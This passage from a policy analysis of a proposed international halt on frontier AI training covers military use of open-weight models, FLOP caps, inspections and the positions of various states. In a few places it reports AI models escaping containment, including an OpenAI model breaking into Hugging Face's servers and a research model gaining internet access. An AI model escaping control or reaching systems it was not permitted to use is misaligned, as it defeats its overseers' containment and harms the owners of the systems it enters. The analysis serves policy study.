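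The PLA has since turned to Chinese models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement requests for tools built on DeepSeek over a six-month period. That is a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters reported in BusinessWorld that it had seen a dozen such tenders, and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all of Cheung and Lau's documents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed three years of PLA documents. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

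A tender shows what an army wants to buy, which may differ greatly from what its units use. Cheung and Lau did find signed contracts and some trials, and a senior fighter-aircraft engineer said in 2025 that the design team was using DeepSeek. But Chinese military experts disagree about its value, and some warn that it can give unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

Most American systems known to be in regular use are closed models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

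### Why public weights suit secret work

An army can copy a public model onto a network with no outside connection. This protects secrets, and the model keeps working if an enemy jams communications or destroys a distant data center. The army can also train the model on classified records, or let it search them, without showing the records to a supplier.

A supplier can't withdraw the model or restrict its use either. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes", and after the talks failed it designated the company a supply chain risk. Over the following months, the Pentagon moved its classified AI work to other suppliers, and by September 2026 it had moved about 90%.

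A model trained to avoid helping with violence may also refuse ordinary military questions. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An army could train the refusals away itself if the model's weights were public.

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with other closed ones, from OpenAI and xAI. It could do so because the United States has several frontier developers. Most countries have none, so public weights matter more to their governments. But an enemy can download the same public model and look for ways to mislead it.

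### Would adaptation stay within the caps?

Three military models have enough published detail for a rough upper limit on their training:

| Model | Starting model | Published detail | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | An early Llama, 13 billion parameters | 100,000 military dialogues | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Salute-LLM | Qwen3-8B-Base | About 166 hours of chip time on Nvidia B200s | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
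| EdgeRunner 20B | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 1.6 million records, ten passes | 8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The figures for ChatBIT and EdgeRunner assume ten passes over the data, 4,096 tokens in every record, and the use of every parameter for every token. The figure for Salute-LLM, which comes from *SALUTE* (2026), assumes the chips ran at full 16-bit speed throughout. The real totals are probably much lower.

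All three fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report and permission, so armed forces could continue this kind of work without telling anyone. However, FitzGerald's team at EdgeRunner AI made more than 40 training runs to find good settings. The draft counts large searches of this kind as training, so on the same generous assumptions the whole project would still have been legal but would have needed permission.

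*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares a small model that runs on a laptop with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, partly because some of the tests were short. On 142 questions about cyber operations, the small model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, but chance could explain the difference. The company that built the model wrote the tests and keeps them secret, and they mostly measure knowledge of military documents rather than the ability to carry out an operation.

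An army could also adapt a much larger model. With 10²² FLOP, it could train Kimi K2.5 on about 52 billion tokens, or very roughly 80 million pages, which would cover a large secret archive.

The cap would restrict more ambitious projects. Suppose a military cyber command trained a public model on hacking tasks as intensively as Cursor trained Composer 2 on programming. By the earlier estimate, this training would exceed the post-training limit about 170 times over. Such projects may already exist in secret, since armed forces have little reason to publish their largest ones.

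### What a halt would take away

Armed forces and intelligence services would mainly lose the next jump in capability, which would matter most for hacking. It took OpenAI's models about four months to go from never breaking into AISI's hardest test network to always doing so. Under a halt, an intelligence service would forgo the next improvement of that size, both for attacking foreign networks and for finding weaknesses in its own. It would also face weaker attackers than it would without a halt, if its rivals complied.

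Intelligence services would lose less in translating, summarizing and searching documents, because existing models already do this. Better models might help more with judging what an adversary intends. That benefit is hard to measure, because analysts often don't learn whether they were right.

Services that rely on public models would be worse off than the Pentagon. Under the MIRI draft, American forces could keep using the best closed models that existed when the agreement began. A service that relied on public models would stay several months behind in hacking throughout the halt, unless somebody published a stronger existing model. Without a halt, it could expect to download a model with similar hacking abilities about half a year later.

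Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, argues that relying on a single model was a mistake because that model might have fallen behind the frontier and put American forces at a disadvantage. A halt would remove much of that worry if everyone obeyed it, but would make it worse if a rival might be breaking the halt in secret, which is the case military planners usually prepare for.

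Armed forces also have not made full use of existing models. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from the government systems, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it suggests that some units could gain more from better software and access than from a new model. The MIRI draft would allow most such improvements.

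### Inspectors at secret sites

The MIRI draft makes no exception for armed forces. Its rule on declaring clusters would cover military and intelligence data centers, even those that have nothing to do with AI, and states would have to give the centers' locations.

Commanders would object that this amounts to a list of targets, particularly since the draft allows military strikes on data centers as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991 as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons. But both countries also had missile submarines, which are hard to find at sea, whereas a large data center can't move.

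The draft would allow more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. This arrangement would also weaken the checks where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. For example, power meters alone can't reliably detect disguised training runs near the cap.

A training run above 10²² FLOP would expose more, since inspectors could see any classified records in the training data. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but the technical body could demand copies of the model during and after training. Those copies could reveal classified text, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

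The draft is also unclear about who else would see the results. One article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Under another, members will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A French or Indian defense ministry would want that contradiction resolved before it trained a large model on its secrets. Until then, it would probably keep its training runs below 10²² FLOP.

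The Executive Council would have to approve each search of an undeclared site, so the United States and China could veto inspections of their own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its own executive council's members vote to stop it. Blocking a search would make other governments suspicious but would not give them evidence.

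Earlier treaties found several ways to inspect a site without revealing everything in it:

| Treaty | What inspectors could check | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Vehicles leaving a former missile plant that were large enough to carry a banned missile | The inside of the plant |
| START I (1991) | Nearly all the measurements that a missile transmitted during a test flight | Much of the missile's design |
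| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | A suspected site, within limits negotiated on the spot | Papers and equipment unrelated to chemical weapons |

These methods work less well for AI. A missile has to leave the factory on a truck that inspectors can weigh or X-ray, but a model can leave on a disk. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may cover equipment and log off its computers. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but in a data center they need to inspect the computers themselves.

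START I is the most useful precedent, because each side shared measurements from its missile tests without having to share the missiles' designs. A military data center could share power readings and records of which chips were running while keeping its code private. The other side can't yet tell from those readings how much training has taken place, so the state would probably also have to divide the chips into small, isolated groups.

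A state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. During that time, others could watch the suspected site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That is enough to stop anyone from removing thousands of chips, but an operator could delete the code and weights in minutes. Inspectors would find an undeclared cluster, which would itself be a violation, but they might never learn what the operator had trained on it.

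### What a military exemption would leave

States usually avoid disputes over their armed forces and intelligence services by exempting them from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and Israel signed in 2024, excludes national defense and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

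Exemptions for armed forces and intelligence services do less damage to rules that mainly protect consumers and citizens' rights than they would to a limit on training. If an AI agreement included them, a government could hire a company to train a frontier model for its armed forces, using the same chips and engineers as before.

The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, partly because other states could not reliably detect underground tests. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons for decades.

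An AI agreement with an unlimited military exemption would still make public models improve much more slowly, because companies could not sell new frontier models to the public and armed forces would be unlikely to publish theirs. This would reduce the dangers of wide access. But the exemption would let the race between governments continue, and the agreement would do little to prevent loss of control, since a military model could escape control as easily as a commercial one. States without frontier developers would no longer get a steady supply of better public models, while American and Chinese forces continued to improve their own.

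A limited exemption could work better. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreements, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. The state must tell the agency how much material it has withdrawn, but need not disclose secrets about the submarine.

States could similarly reserve a fixed number of chips for secret work, and inspectors would count the chips without examining what they were used for. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16 years on 1,000 exempt H100s but two months on 100,000. Keeping the exemption small would therefore prevent the largest secret runs, at least until better methods made runs of that size unnecessary, but would still allow a lot of adaptation of public models.

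Armed forces would ask for a large exemption, because they also need chips to run models. One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro fills the memory of about 35 H100s, so 1,000 H100s could hold at most 28 copies. A ministry that wanted thousands of copies would have to run most of them on declared chips, but it could keep the exempt chips for its most secret work.

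## Would the states concerned accept such limits, and for how long?

In the autumn of 2026, the American, Chinese and British governments all called for some form of cooperation on the dangers of AI. Their main statements didn't propose a cap on training, an agreed limit on chips or a ban on research, but they give some idea of what each government might accept and what it would want in return.

### The United States

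The United States has the most to give up because it leads in AI, although it would keep its finished models. In return, no Chinese company could overtake it, and its own companies would stop racing one another toward systems they might not be able to control. The second benefit matters only to a government that takes the risk of losing control seriously.

President Trump's statements point in different directions. In late September, after his summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for handling serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Both governments confirmed the plan, but *Trump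 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit.

On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete example, saying that both leaders want people always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

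These positions are consistent if "guardrails" means promises between two powers that leave each free to train whatever models it likes. Bessent had described the relationship that way before the trip. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two countries to keep competing while they share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents.

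The American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to strain the détente. Washington is evidently willing to limit computing power as long as the limits apply to others. It can tighten or drop an export rule by itself, whereas the MIRI draft would give China a veto and let Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

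### China

A halt would keep China in second place, about seven months behind the United States by Finke's estimate. In return, China would get an American halt, which it cannot get any other way.

The most striking Chinese statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 2026), an essay by Qing Yuan on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people don't expect and might even threaten human survival, and concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. MIRI bases its case for a halt on much the same fear.

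But the essay calls for red lines that nobody may cross and room for industry to experiment, not for slower development. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and leaving the hard ones until the countries trust each other more. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary published on the journal's website in July, was blunter. It responded to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, and argued that the answer to the danger was better governance and by no means a refusal to develop AI.

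Beijing also distrusts the people who ask for restraint. In the opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Chinese officials see calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The *Qiushi* essay criticizes repeated unilateral export controls and small groups of countries that exclude the developing world. It calls for AI governance through the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

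The MIRI draft would address only part of these complaints, since the United States could still veto China's purchases of chip-making equipment. China would help run the agreement, but control would still be limited to two countries.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). China could change these standards without asking a rival, so they would commit it to much less than a cap would. They could still help a later agreement by giving officials practice in inspecting Chinese developers. Those developers are not preparing to stop, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

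### When would both want to stop?

The leader and its follower benefit from a freeze under opposite conditions. Suppose the United States is 8 index points ahead of China. If American models improve faster, the gap will widen, so China gains by freezing it at 8. If Chinese models improve by three points a month and American ones by two, the gap will close in eight months, so the United States gains by freezing it.

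Two governments that agree about the trend and care only about their relative position therefore cannot both benefit from such limits. They could both sign if each expected to fall behind, if one compensated the other, or if both feared the technology more than they feared each other. The passage on human survival in *Qiushi* matters because of the last possibility. It commits China to nothing, but a government that believed what it says would have a reason to accept second place.

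It is hard to tell how strongly either leadership believes this. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

### Britain and the states further behind

Britain has offered the most detailed plan of the three, and it asks for much less than a halt. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warns of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

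- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails limits training or chips. The first could in principle justify such a limit, if nobody could show that a planned model would stay under control. But as written, the compact is closer to the audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty than to the MIRI draft. The last guardrail is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who uses them.

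Britain would give up little under the compact. It already has a respected testing body, AISI, whose expertise Burnham is offering to other countries, and the latest budget put another £500 million into work that includes testing frontier AI and cyber defense. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek the international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law. But the G20 works by consensus, so the text can only be as strong as the United States and China allow.

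Britain would lose more under the MIRI draft than under its own plan. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the research ban would stop much of the company's work there. Britain would also have no veto. But it would gain protection from stronger hacking models, which it has reason to value. Burnham said that a recent attack on the government department responsible for welfare payments appeared to have involved AI tools.

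Most other countries have no such laboratory, and would mainly lose the steady arrival of better public models.

### Would a freeze make inequality permanent?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, while all other members promised never to acquire one. The five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for those negotiations and no limit on the size of the five arsenals, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

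Many governments came to resent the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Finke counts 95 signatories to a later treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of those states has nuclear weapons.

A halt to frontier training could cause similar resentment. A state that relies on public models trails the frontier by some months, and a halt would make that gap permanent unless somebody published a stronger existing model. According to World Bank figures that 青原 cites, a few developed countries already have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. 青原 warns against creating a new historical injustice.

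The objection also comes from outside China. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes a warning from Anthropic seriously but rejects its use as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

Defenders of a halt can reply that, unlike the NPT, it would bind the leader too. American and Indian companies would face the same cap on training. If the leader is pulling away, followers are better off with a fixed gap than a growing one. This reply is strong on the quality of models but weaker on their quantity, because a cap on training would still let the leader buy more chips and run more copies of the models it has.

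An equal ceiling on chips would answer that point, but the countries with the most chips would have to agree to it. A less demanding answer would be to share the benefits of existing models. The *Qiushi* essay calls for computing power, training and lightweight applications for developing countries, and a halt would still allow all of these. Guaranteed access to closed models would do more, because it would narrow the gap that the halt preserves.

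The NPT first ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. After that, states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the five recognized nuclear-weapon states did too little to disarm.

### How long the halt lasts is part of the price

In the earlier illustration, each state gives up 1.5 index points of progress a month in a joint halt under a realistic cap. Over five years that is 90 points, or four and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody knows whether progress would have continued at that pace, but a government asked to stop for twenty years, as *A Narrow Path* proposes, would give up far more than one asked to stop for five.

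Existing treaties give little guidance on when such a halt should end. Finke surveyed eight agreements or treaty systems and found that none sets out precise conditions for ending it because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly say how a dissatisfied member may leave:

| Agreement | Length | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
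| NPT (1968) | 25 years, now indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognize |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | One year | Members agreed on research first and limits later |
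| START I (1991) | 15 years | Six months | Later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | Nobody has left |

Finke proposes four criteria, in order of importance, for any condition that would relax a limit on training. It should track whether the danger has fallen, leave states enough freedom that they don't break the agreement to regain it, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. The first and third criteria can conflict. A fixed end date, for example, is perfectly verifiable, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has fallen, and developers who expected the halt to end could spend its last year preparing to race.

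Conditions tied to safety are harder to write. States could ask a council of experts whether development had become safe, but the experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed them. A test of safeguards could also mislead. In one study Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

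Ending a halt only after a period without AI incidents would work especially badly now. People would keep using and misusing public models during the halt, so incidents would continue whether or not the next generation was safe. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause an incident on purpose.

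Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the limits first and the conditions later. The halt would run for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

Much depends on what happens when the states disagree. Under Finke's plan, extending the halt beyond five years requires agreement, so the government least worried about AI could end it then. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each have a veto over raising the cap, so the more worried of the two could keep it in place indefinitely, as could one that was simply satisfied with its position under the cap. Finke's rule makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also makes the halt less dependable.

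Governments would also consider how long they expected a halt to last, not just its official length. If members could repeatedly extend a five-year halt by two years, and each extension had a 50% chance of passing, the halt would last seven years on average, or 23 years if the chance were 90%.

### How much warning should a departing state give?

Finke's proposed agreement would let a state leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is based on construction speed, so that members are free to respond before an outsider with enough chips can finish a data center to house them. The fastest construction so far took around four months, though the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months. If construction became faster, the notice period would have to shrink. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically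 build frontier AI.

The MIRI draft would protect the remaining members much better, because it requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would hand over or disable its large clusters. Under Finke's version, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would give four months' notice and keep its chips, so it could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about six months after announcing its departure. But a government that feared being bound by the agreement while an outsider caught up would find Finke's version easier to sign.

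### OpenAI's eleven-day stop

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

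Stopping is therefore technically easy for an organization that controls its own chips, because it can save a model's weights, switch off the training run and continue later. The pause was also easy to end, because OpenAI was fixing a particular fault in how it contained its models. A halt meant to last until superintelligence is safe has no comparable repair to mark its end.

The pause is weak evidence about what states would accept. OpenAI decided alone when to stop and when to start again, and did not need a rival's inspectors to confirm either. At two index points a month, eleven days set it back by less than one point, whereas a state would be giving up years of progress. The pause also did not require competitors to stop. Finke recounts that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favor a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement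 was feasible. A company can pause briefly on its own, but a long pause would require such an agreement.

### Which restraint might each accept?

No government has answered this question publicly, so what follows is a judgement from their interests and from what they have said.

The United States would probably object least to a training-run cap, because it would keep its chips, its finished models and most of the income from them. It would most strongly resist a ceiling on chips, since it has so many, and would resist a research ban nearly as much, since AI is now speeding up its laboratories' research. Even a training-run cap looks unachievable while Trump opposes global rules, unless a serious incident changes the politics.

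China might also accept a cap if it bound American companies equally and Washington relaxed its export controls. An equal ceiling on chips would favor China, because the United States would have more to give up. A ceiling based on what each side already owns would look to China like a continuation of the export controls. China would find the research ban hardest to accept, because its developers use better methods to make up for having fewer chips.

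Britain and other states with some AI industry would accept audits and incident reports more readily than a cap, a research ban or a low ceiling on chips. If the two leading states agreed on a cap, most of these states would probably follow, provided it had an end date and came with access to good models. States with no AI industry would give up little at first under a cap and a research ban. They have more reason to oppose a low ceiling on chips, which would restrict how widely they could ever use existing models.

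A cap is therefore the most likely of the three to win broad support, especially if it has a fixed term. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. That falls short of even the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, in which both would declare some of their chips.
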